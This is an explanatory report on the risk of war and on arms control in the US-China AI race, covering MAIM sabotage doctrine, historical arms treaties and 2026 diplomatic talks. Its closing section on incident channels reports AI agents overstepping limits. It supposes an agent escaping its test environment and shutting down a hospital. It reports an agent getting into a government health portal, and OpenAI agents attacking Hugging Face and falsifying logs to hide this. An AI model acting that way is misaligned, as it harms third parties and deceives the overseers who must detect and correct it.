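2. If it waits, the rising state can insist on what it would gain by fighting later, which is (p + Δ)(1 − d). The declining state keeps the rest, 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d).
3. Fighting now is therefore better if Δ(1 − d) > d.

To provoke an attack, the shift in power must be large compared with what war would destroy. If war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, the rising state's chance of winning has to grow by more than 25 percentage points. If war destroys half or more, no shift is large enough. The shift also has to be fast, because a declining state loses little by waiting a year to decide if the shift takes 20 years.

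The starting probability p drops out of the condition, so the incentive to attack depends on how much the balance will change, not on who is ahead. The follower has less reason to attack when the lead stays at eight months than when it is growing from two months to eight.

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investments rather than economic growth. If a rival can see the investment, it can threaten to attack, and in their model this threat deters the investment and so avoids war. Hidden investments are more dangerous because a state may hope to finish a weapon in secret, and its rival, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over suspected weapons programmes and afterwards found no stockpiles. An AI project is only partly visible, since its data centres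 are easy to see but the models in them are not.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A steady lead of six to nine months in models is unlikely to shift the military balance by 25 percentage points in a year, because armed forces adopt new models slowly. But some fear that AI will speed up AI research so much that a country with a modest lead could build superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks) before the follower can react. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to this case and argues that the risk of war is significant, mainly because of the commitment problem.

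Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect sabotage instead. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state that builds superintelligence can dominate all others if it keeps control of the AI, and puts everyone in danger if it loses control. States would therefore disable a rival's project before it was finished, and each government would hold back because it expected this. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and believe that it already exists without any treaty.

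The steps they describe begin with espionage to find out how far a project has got. Covert sabotage comes next, followed by open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and then physical strikes, which they think would probably be unnecessary. The last step is wider hostilities, which could include threats against targets unrelated to AI.

They also set out what would keep such a standoff stable. Each side has to know which steps the other might take, so that it does not mistake a cyberattack for the start of a war. Both have to be able to tell a data centre used to pursue superintelligence from one that runs ordinary AI services, which calls for inspections as well as spying. Data centres should be far from cities, and neither side should try to make its own data centres invulnerable. Governments also have to keep large numbers of advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless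 regimes, whom the threat might not deter.

Sabotage differs from nuclear retaliation in that it removes a danger to the state that carries it out, while retaliation does little for a country that has already been destroyed. This makes the threat of sabotage easier to believe, but governments may also carry it out more readily. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Stuxnet computer worm, which sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. A leading country can also have a motive for preventive attack if its rival is catching up. They note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, when the United States was far ahead.

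### Finding and stopping a dangerous project

A government can only deter a project that it notices in time. Public benchmarks don't help much because they leave out unreleased models. Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on spies, and they think most AI companies are easy to penetrate. That may be true today, but Aschenbrenner and others want American companies to guard their secrets much better, which would make it harder for China to track their progress.

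The political scientist Sarah Kreps considers this kind of uncertainty the main danger. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, she argues that states are most likely to miscalculate while nobody knows how close a rival is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people. She therefore suggests that faster and more open development might be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, which states that feared sabotage would be reluctant to provide.

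Even with good intelligence, a government has to decide when to act. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but companies automate AI research a little at a time, and no single step marks the start of a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect sabotage if any rival believes the state's AI project poses an unacceptable risk. The most nervous government then sets the threshold for sabotage, and the other side may not know what it is. They list steps a state might take, but acknowledge that defining the thresholds for acting is one of the hard, open-ended problems.

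The project might also be hard to stop, especially if its data centre were buried. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that burying a large data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A buried centre would still be open to hackers, disloyal staff and sabotage during construction. This is a good reply about burial, but a developer could also spread the work over many ordinary sites and keep copies of its model weights elsewhere. If it then lost a data centre, it would lose months of computing but still have the model and know how to build it.

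### Keeping sabotage limited

A government may attack because it believes the fighting would stay limited. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) warns that cyberattacks and conventional strikes are tempting because they seem less likely than nuclear strikes to bring massive retaliation.

Secrecy can prevent a crisis, because a government does not retaliate for an attack it never notices. But secrecy also weakens deterrence. Karl Mueller of the research organisation RAND, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, stresses that a state cannot credibly threaten to punish sabotage if it may never learn who was responsible. The uncertainty could also cause false alarms, because training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons and a nervous government might blame its rival for a software fault.

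Attacks on data centres would also hurt the follower more, because it has fewer chips to lose. If the United States and China each destroyed chips worth five percentage points of the world's AI compute, the American advantage would grow from about 7:1 to 13:1. China would therefore have reason to threaten something other than data centres, and a dispute about AI could spread. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

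### Do nuclear weapons already deter?

Fearon developed the theory behind the argument for preventive war, but he doubts that AI will shift power enough to justify one. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even a country with far better AI could not safely invade one with well-protected nuclear weapons. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

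To cancel that protection, AI would have to help the attacker destroy nearly all the weapons at once or stop every one that was launched. Fearon points out that a disarming strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse. The defender could add decoys, hide or move its weapons and disconnect their controls from outside networks. Hendrycks and colleagues are less confident in the protection. They suggest that AI might reveal where submarines and mobile launchers are, make missile defence work, or produce a weapon nobody has thought of.

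An extension of Powell's model shows how much depends on this disagreement. In an example with invented numbers, sabotage has a 50% chance of preventing the shift in power but may also start a war immediately.

| | Follower's share if it does nothing | Highest chance of war at which sabotage still pays |
|---|---|---|
| War destroys a fifth of what is at stake, and the leader's chance of winning will rise from 50% to 70% | 44% | 67% |
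| Nuclear war destroys nine tenths, and the leader's chance of winning will rise from 50% to 70% | 93% | 1% |
| Nuclear war destroys nine tenths today, but AI will later give the leader a 95% chance of winning a war that destroys only a tenth | 14.5% | 81% |

In the first case, the shift of 20 points is too small to justify a war, but sabotage is worthwhile unless war is very likely to follow. This supports Hendrycks and colleagues' view that states would turn to sabotage first. In the second, nuclear weapons make the shift almost irrelevant, as Fearon argues. In the third, the follower expects to lose the protection of its nuclear weapons and will take enormous risks to keep it. The 81% is too high to take literally, because a gamble on catastrophe counts the same as any other bet in the model. The difference between 1% and 81% depends entirely on whether the follower believes that AI will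 let the leader disarm it.

That belief could cause an attack even if it is wrong. Mueller emphasises that leaders act on what they think a technology can do. Fearon considers a planned nuclear first strike unlikely, but he accepts that even modest improvements in the ability to carry one out could set off an arms race and make a crisis more dangerous. He recommends making nuclear forces harder to destroy.

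### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind racing to build superintelligence imply that racing could provoke an attack. Supporters of an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence assume that it would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and understand this. If so, China and Russia would see the project as a threat to their survival and have reason to attack it. They would hold back only if they did not grasp its importance, did not know about it, or believed they could win the race themselves. Failing to grasp its importance would contradict the assumption that states understand the advantage, and they are unlikely to miss a project that needs so many chips.

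The remaining exception is a problem for McGuire's strategy of widening the lead until China gives up hope of catching up. Katzke and Futerman argue that this hope keeps a rival from attacking. A rival that lost it could either attack or make a deal, depending on whether it trusted the leader to keep the deal after becoming even stronger.

Katzke and Futerman also warn that a machine able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it. They add that if the state kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power to undermine democracy at home.

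One analysis concludes that superintelligence is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a state values joint restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, both sides racing at 1 and being left behind at 0. It should hold back if it thinks the other side is more than 50% likely to do so. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone would be worth more than joint restraint, say 5, and the state would race whatever it expected the other side to do. RAND models the situation as a prisoner's dilemma and finds that incentives favour acceleration until states have ways to coordinate. In either case, a promise alone is not enough to secure restraint.

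Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about checking that both sides hold back, because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI. That expectation is doubtful if companies keep pursuing superintelligence with the same chips and methods they use for commercial products. Their argument is also weak against someone who wants to lead in AI for economic reasons and does not expect AI to defeat nuclear deterrence.

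### Reducing the motive to attack

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assessed MAIM for RAND, and Mazarr and Mueller have since proposed alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled forces, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down.

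In Powell's terms, resilience reduces Δ. A state that can withstand a rival's new capabilities loses less when the rival gets them first, so it has less reason to attack. Resilience also makes sabotage less likely to succeed, which is nearly the opposite of MAIM's approach, since MAIM depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. Resilience seems the safer choice where it works, because it does not require a government to judge correctly when a rival has gone too far. But it would also remove a restraint on a state determined to dominate.

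The rising state can also reduce the motive to attack. Fearon notes that it may benefit from giving away or limiting some of its new strength, as European powers once did when they let others gain territory in compensation. An American government could share chips or the benefits of AI, though sharing chips would narrow the lead it wanted to keep. Brundage would accept military threats only in extreme cases and only to enforce agreed safety standards. Both sides would then know in advance what might bring an attack.

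Preventive action would become more likely if AI research suddenly accelerated in one country but not the other, or if tests showed that AI could track submarines reliably. Talk of permanent dominance could have a similar effect. Katzke and Futerman point to Amodei's 2024 hope that democracies could use AI to turn their superiority into an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. An attack would be less likely if the gap were steady, both sides' nuclear forces were well protected, and the follower had a credible prospect of sharing in the benefits.

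Outsiders may not be able to tell whether sabotage has begun. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that unpredictable training results can hide an attack, and a company that discovered the sabotage might prefer to keep quiet.

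## What happened to arms control when one side was ahead?

McGuire's view is that a follower with no hope of catching up will accept limits. Five negotiations from the last century can test this, because in each of them one side led, or seemed about to lead, in the weapon under discussion. Some ended in a treaty and others did not, and the size of the lead does not explain the difference.

### The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922

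After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships, and the United States could afford to build far more than Japan. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the three countries stop building, scrap many ships and fix their fleets of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) at a ratio of 10:10:6. Japan's delegates wanted 10:7.

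The difference mattered because naval planners assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack had to be about 50% larger than the defender's. At 10:7 the American fleet would be 43% larger than Japan's, slightly too small to attack with confidence. At 10:6 it would be 67% larger. The encyclopaedia 1914-1918-online notes that the two navies made basically the same assessment, so the United States wanted 10:6 and Japan wanted 10:7.

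The Americans also knew the least Japan would accept. Herbert Yardley's codebreaking office deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months, according to the U.S. Army's *Military Intelligence*. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, credits him with discovering that Japan would settle for less than its negotiators were asking. Hughes held out for a 10:6 ratio and got it.

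Kato Tomosaburo, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, accepted the lower ratio over the protests of his own officers. The navy was taking about a third of the government's budget, and in an unrestricted race Japan would probably have ended up with less than 60% of the American fleet. Kato saw that the treaty would also make the Americans reduce their fleet (National WWII Museum, *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*). In return, he obtained a ban on further fortification of islands in the western Pacific, including Guam and the Philippines, so the larger American fleet would have no strong base near Japan. One American critic, in Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), called the argument over the ratio a "cloud of dust" that hid Japan's real objective.

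The limits lasted until the end of 1936. Many Japanese officers had always resented them, and the officers' influence grew after a second treaty extended limits to cruisers in 1930. Yardley's 1931 memoir revealed the codebreaking, which gave opponents another grievance. Japan occupied Manchuria, gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and then demanded parity.

Leaving the naval treaties did not help Japan, because the United States also resumed building warships. In 1941 Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from roughly 70% of the size of the American fleet to about 30% by 1944. This expected decline was one reason Japan attacked when it did, which fits Powell's account of preventive war.

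### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It had just nine that year and 13 the next, according to the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. Nobody in Washington knew how long the monopoly would last. In September 1945 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, had told President Truman that the Soviet Union might need anywhere from four to 20 years to build a bomb. He argued in his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* that the date mattered much less than making sure the Soviets were cooperative partners by then.

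American estimates of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb became more confident and less accurate over time. According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), analysts in October 1946 expected one between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they considered mid-1953 most likely, and they repeated this on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. They relied on pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had too little good uranium, even though a source at a chemical plant in eastern Germany had reported shipments of 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. That was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal, and the whole United States made only three to five tons of calcium a year.

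Truman's representative, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity and license the rest. No country could use its Security Council veto to protect itself from punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946).

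The order of the plan's steps favoured the United States, which was ahead. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that an early step was a survey of Soviet uranium, before the United States would have given up much. They call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since Washington could have learned what it wanted and then withdrawn. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, made the same objection, writing that the Soviets had only two cards, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium, and that the plan asked them to show both at once.

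The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal that favoured his side just as heavily. All countries would destroy their atomic weapons within three months and keep their vetoes, with no provision for inspections. Truman refused to "throw away our gun" without assurance that others could not arm, as American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* recounts. In November Stalin approved adding inspection bodies to the Soviet position, according to cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The concession probably meant little. The bodies would have belonged to the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto, and a Soviet scientific adviser had just complained that his side seemed to oppose verification altogether.

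In December 1946 the UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Gromyko said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb.

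Zaidi and Dafoe think that better diplomacy would not have saved the plan. They believe parity in both nuclear and conventional forces is one of the few changes that might have, because it would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find. They also find that Americans worried too little about an arms race because they expected to stay ahead. The monopoly lasted four years, the low end of Stimson's range.

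### The Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963

By 1963 both sides had hydrogen bombs, but the United States had many more weapons. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, said the country had "tens of thousands" of warheads and called its nuclear forces "manifestly superior", according to Realtime1960s' *Highlights of Secretary McNamara’s Senate Testimony Today*. The Soviet Union was ahead in the size of the bombs it had tested.

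The two governments had tried since 1958 to ban all nuclear tests but had failed, mainly because they disagreed over inspections. Seismographs could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. Washington wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites, and Moscow considered this spying. In July 1963 they left out underground tests and agreed within 12 days to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Each side could monitor those tests from its own territory.

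Supporters of the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty told the Senate that it would preserve the American lead. McNamara argued that underground tests, which the treaty still allowed, were harder and more expensive, and that the United States had more experience with them, so the Soviets would catch up more slowly than they would without a ban. According to the State Department's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff would accept a limited ban only if it did not significantly weaken the United States relative to the Soviet Union.

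Thomas Power, the general in charge of American nuclear bombers and missiles, drew the opposite conclusion and doubted that the United States "can or would" keep its superiority under the treaty (Time's *Of Treaties & Togas*). The physicist Edward Teller worried that the Soviets had learned things from their big atmospheric tests that Americans now never could, particularly about missile defence. McNamara listed six things in reply that determined how well a missile defence worked. Only two of them, warhead technology and resistance to the radar blackout that a nuclear explosion causes, depended on atmospheric tests (Time's *The Atomic Arsenal*).

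The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout, although France and China went on testing in the atmosphere. It did much less to slow the arms race. According to a critical essay in The New York Review of Books, total testing increased, and engineers used underground tests to perfect new weapons, including missiles with several warheads.

The treaty also did not keep the United States ahead overall. It did not limit missiles, and the Soviet Union built them so quickly that the two countries were roughly equal by 1972, according to the Defense Department's official history. This may be why Moscow could sign a treaty that American officials openly described as good for American superiority.

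### Multiple warheads and SALT I, 1969–1972

The weapons that came out of the underground tests included the MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle), which lets one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. The United States first tested one in 1968 and deployed it in 1970. The Soviet Union was about five years behind.

MIRVs make it more tempting to strike first. If an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying a missile in its silo, it must use two single-warhead missiles to destroy one, but a missile with ten warheads can destroy five. Soviet missiles were larger than American ones and could carry more warheads, so MIRVs would eventually be worth more to the Soviet Union, which developed them second. According to the Pentagon's history, a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles could have destroyed the American land-based force.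 With ten warheads each, 200 missiles would have carried enough to aim two at each of America's 1,000 Minuteman silos.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) opened in November 1969, before either country had deployed MIRVs (multiple warheads on one missile that can each hit a different target). In April 1970 the Americans proposed banning both testing and deployment of MIRVs, with on-site inspections. The Soviets proposed banning production and deployment but allowing testing. The Americans had already done much of their testing, so a test ban would have left them with knowledge that the Soviets lacked. The Soviet proposal would have let the Soviets catch up on testing while the Americans gave up a weapon that was nearly ready. The two sides did not narrow their differences, and the agreements of May 1972 limited missile launchers and missile defences but not the number of warheads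 on a missile.

The Soviet Union tested its own MIRVs in 1973 and began deploying them within two years. Henry Kissinger, who had run the talks as national security adviser, told reporters in December 1974, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) calls this the closest he came to second-guessing his record on arms control. Another article on that site, Arms Control Wonk (2016), argues that every key participant, including Kissinger, knew what would happen.

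Kieninger, in *Diverting the Arms Race*, blames the failure to ban MIRVs on President Nixon and Kissinger, who wanted to restore American superiority and misjudged how quickly the Soviets would follow. Some in the State Department supported a ban, and the Senate had urged the negotiators to deal with MIRVs.

Kissinger argues that no ban on MIRVs was available. In Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, he writes that the Soviets ignored American hints about one. He adds that MIRVs were the only new American offensive programme with funding during the Vietnam War, when Soviet missile numbers were rising fast, and that he doubted Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to threaten American silos. The Soviet insistence on testing supports his first point. But if the American government had badly wanted a ban, it could have dropped its demand for on-site inspections and tried to rely on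 monitoring flight tests, which both sides could observe from a distance. It never made that offer, so we don't know whether the Soviets would have refused.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative, 1985–1987

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme to shoot down nuclear missiles, partly from space. The American lead was only a prospect, and many American scientists doubted that the system would ever work. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Star Wars’ Plan Stirs Soviet Fears of U.S. Arms Superiority* noted at the time that Moscow ridiculed the system as easy to evade, yet insisted on restricting it. Even an imperfect defence might stop the few Soviet missiles left after an American first strike, and the research might produce other weapons.

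At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing to eliminate all their nuclear weapons within ten years. The talks failed over where the United States could test its planned missile defences, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). In the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks*, Reagan offers not to withdraw for ten years from the ABM Treaty, the part of SALT I that limited missile defences, but wants to continue the research, development and testing that it permitted. Gorbachev wants research confined to the laboratory for those ten years. Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, blames both Gorbachev's fear of a space race and Reagan's "misguided commitment" to the programme (Yonas 2016).

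Reagan also promised to share the technology. Gorbachev answered that the United States would not even share equipment for dairies. Proposals to share the benefits of AI would face the same problem, since the leading country would be promising to share technology that it currently refuses to sell.

In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped tying an agreement on medium-range missiles to SDI. Ten months later he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviets destroyed 1,846 missiles and the Americans 846. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, stress that Moscow gave up some of its most advanced systems, including the Oka missile.

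Supporters of SDI say it brought the Soviets back to the talks they had left in 1983 and frightened them into large concessions. It may have brought them back, but the claim about concessions is harder to believe, because the biggest one came after Gorbachev had decided that SDI need not prevent an agreement. Soviet scientists had told him they could defeat it cheaply, and he had economic and political reasons to want an agreement anyway. At Reykjavik, SDI clearly obstructed a deal. The United States ended the programme in 1993 without having built a missile shield.

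### Comparing the five cases

| Case | The American advantage | Agreement | What became of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | Could outbuild Japan easily | Fleets fixed at 10:6, in force until 1936 | Japan left the treaty, and the United States then outbuilt it |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Monopoly, but only nine bombs | None | Ended in 1949 |
| Test ban, 1963 | Many more warheads | Ban on all but underground tests | Rough parity by 1972 |
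| MIRVs, 1969–1972 | About five years | None on MIRVs | The Soviets deployed theirs by the mid-1970s |
| SDI, 1985–1987 | A possible future shield | None in 1986; INF Treaty in 1987, with SDI left out | No shield was built |

The Japanese case is the best evidence for McGuire. Kato accepted second place because he thought Japan would do worse in a race. Stalin's refusal also fits, since he expected to catch up. The test ban fits poorly, because the Soviets signed it while they were behind and still meant to catch up. Japan's later withdrawal suggests that an agreement that openly ranks one country second may last only as long as the people who accepted it stay in power.

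In SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit launchers, where they were roughly equal, but not missiles with multiple independently targeted warheads (MIRVs), where the United States was well ahead. This supports the view that parity makes agreement easier. But verification may explain the difference just as well, because satellites could count silos but not the warheads inside each missile.

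The agreements that succeeded left out whatever one side was least willing to give up. Japan preserved its security in its own region, both nuclear powers kept testing underground, and Reagan kept SDI. The drawback was that competition continued in whatever the treaties did not cover.

A temporary lead seems especially hard to bargain with. The leader would get the best terms by trading it away early, but American officials in 1946 and 1969 overestimated how long they would stay ahead, so trading looked unnecessary to them. A follower that knows the lead is temporary has a reason to wait. None of the five cases involved a lead as short as the present one in AI models.

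Five cases cannot settle how a lead affects arms control, partly because historians remember them for their drama. Four involve the same two countries, and each negotiation affected the next. The size of the lead also varied along with much else, including how easy cheating was to detect and who was in power. Adding one more case could change the conclusion. In 1969 the United States renounced biological weapons while it had a strong programme. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them in 1972 and then secretly built the largest such programme in history. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the Baruch Plan is in a sense a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed its outcome. They recommend studying how the people involved reasoned and putting less weight on the result.

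### Where AI differs

States owned the early nuclear programmes, but private companies develop most AI, and Zaidi and Dafoe expect them to keep advancing it whatever governments do. AI is also already part of the economy in a way atomic energy was not in 1946. Baruch could propose putting all dangerous nuclear work under one authority at little cost to industry, but doing the same for AI would mean taking over some of the most valuable companies in the world.

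Espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two in building an atomic bomb, according to the National Security Archive. The Soviets still had to find uranium and build reactors, whereas someone who steals an AI model's weights needs only chips to run the model.

AI also advances much faster than diplomacy has. The SALT I negotiations took 30 months, more than four times the present American lead of six or seven months. If AI talks took as long, a model that negotiators set out to limit could be obsolete, and available in China, well before they finished.

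Zaidi and Dafoe add that nuclear weapons lose much of their extra value once a country can retaliate after any attack, and they see no such plateau for AI. If they are right, neither side would reach a point where it had enough AI capability. Reaching that point with nuclear weapons helped the superpowers accept rough equality in 1972. Writing in 2021, before the United States restricted chip exports to China, they also saw some advantages over 1946, such as great powers knowing more about each other and having less directly opposed interests.

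Campaigners and commentators have drawn different lessons for AI from the Baruch Plan's failure. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that wants international limits on AI, concludes that an agreement should make it politically easier for countries to give up some sovereignty. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The test ban and the INF Treaty support the second suggestion, though in both cases the partial measure was easy to define. A treaty can define missiles by their range, but no one has yet found an equally simple way to define which AI systems a partial ban should cover.

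## What have Washington and Beijing agreed so far?

The United States and China have agreed to keep talking about AI, to warn each other of serious incidents, and to leave decisions about using nuclear weapons to humans. Washington says they have also agreed to keep humans involved in major military operations. Neither government has accepted a limit on how capable its models may become.

### The talks under Biden

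President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023 and authorised their officials to begin talks on AI. The Los Angeles Times reports that Xi seemed serious about setting up an emergency channel for AI. The officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but reached no agreement, because the Americans wanted to talk about runaway AI and the Chinese wanted to talk about export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks warnings about losing control of AI struck Beijing as abstract because Chinese companies were mostly using AI in particular industries.

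Biden and Xi met again in Lima in November 2024 and agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side had to give anything up or let the other check its compliance. Sullivan called the statement "a breaking of the seal" because it showed that the two governments could agree on something about AI. But Donald Trump had won the presidential election 11 days earlier, and his administration did not pursue the dialogue until the spring of 2026.

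### From Beijing to Washington

By the time Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, and American officials wanted an emergency channel like those the two countries already had in other fields. The two governments agreed at the summit to talk about AI safety protocols, according to the Greek news site To Vima. The agreement was not a prominent result, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) opens instead with a promise to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The Center for Strategic and International Studies noted in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* that neither government's summary explicitly mentioned their competition over technology.

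The September summit in Washington went further. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on the emergency channel in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two governments then agreed to create both the channel and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which would meet by November. The White House said they had also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Three days later, Beijing Review still used "AI" in the headline of *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

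Bessent gave the fullest account of American aims in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, and said nobody should have illusions about their differences.

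### What Shenzhen produced

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department restricted the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The most specific result comes from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he described the agreement in two ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. The second version would not cover many smaller decisions.

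The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and always keep it under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The Chinese foreign ministry's summary named no restrictions on military systems, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, so it does not confirm what Bessent said.

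Even if both presidents accept Bessent's version, they have not said how much a human must do. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. If approving the operation is enough, an officer could launch a swarm of drones and let software choose every target. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The Lima statement was easier to interpret because very few people can order the use of nuclear weapons, and they do so by an explicit decision. Human approval of AI-selected strikes could also become a formality. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

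On 20 November Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he did not say what these would be, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply. The Chinese summary promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for the whole relationship, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. It is unclear whether officials exchanged the testing methods Bessent had mentioned ten days earlier.

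The two armed forces' separate channels for avoiding accidents are further along. Defence officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November. A second group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters between the two forces, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). A memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished in November, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves.

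### How an incident channel would work

The channel is meant to keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. Suppose an AI agent in an American laboratory escapes its test environment and shuts down a hospital in Shanghai. Chinese investigators may trace the shutdown to the United States before anyone there realises what has happened. A quick warning could stop Beijing from retaliating and help Chinese engineers block the agent.

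Neither government has published rules for the channel, but specialists told VOA what they think would trigger its use. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, thinks one likely trigger is an autonomous agent getting unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a higher threshold, limited to incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. Triolo's trigger would cover many more events, including some that did no damage. It still wouldn't cover the OpenAI agent that Australia says got into a government health data portal, if read literally, because the victim was in a third country.

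Before the two governments can warn each other, Triolo says, both need domestic rules that require large AI companies to report serious incidents to them. Technical staff, perhaps at an existing AI safety institute, would then judge whether an incident met the agreed threshold and, if so, contact the other government. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, wants the most serious cases, such as an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons, to reach both leaders quickly.

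The first step may be the slowest, because a company has to notice an incident before it can report it. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, they falsified logs to try to hide their activity, and OpenAI took about a week to determine that its own agents were probably responsible.

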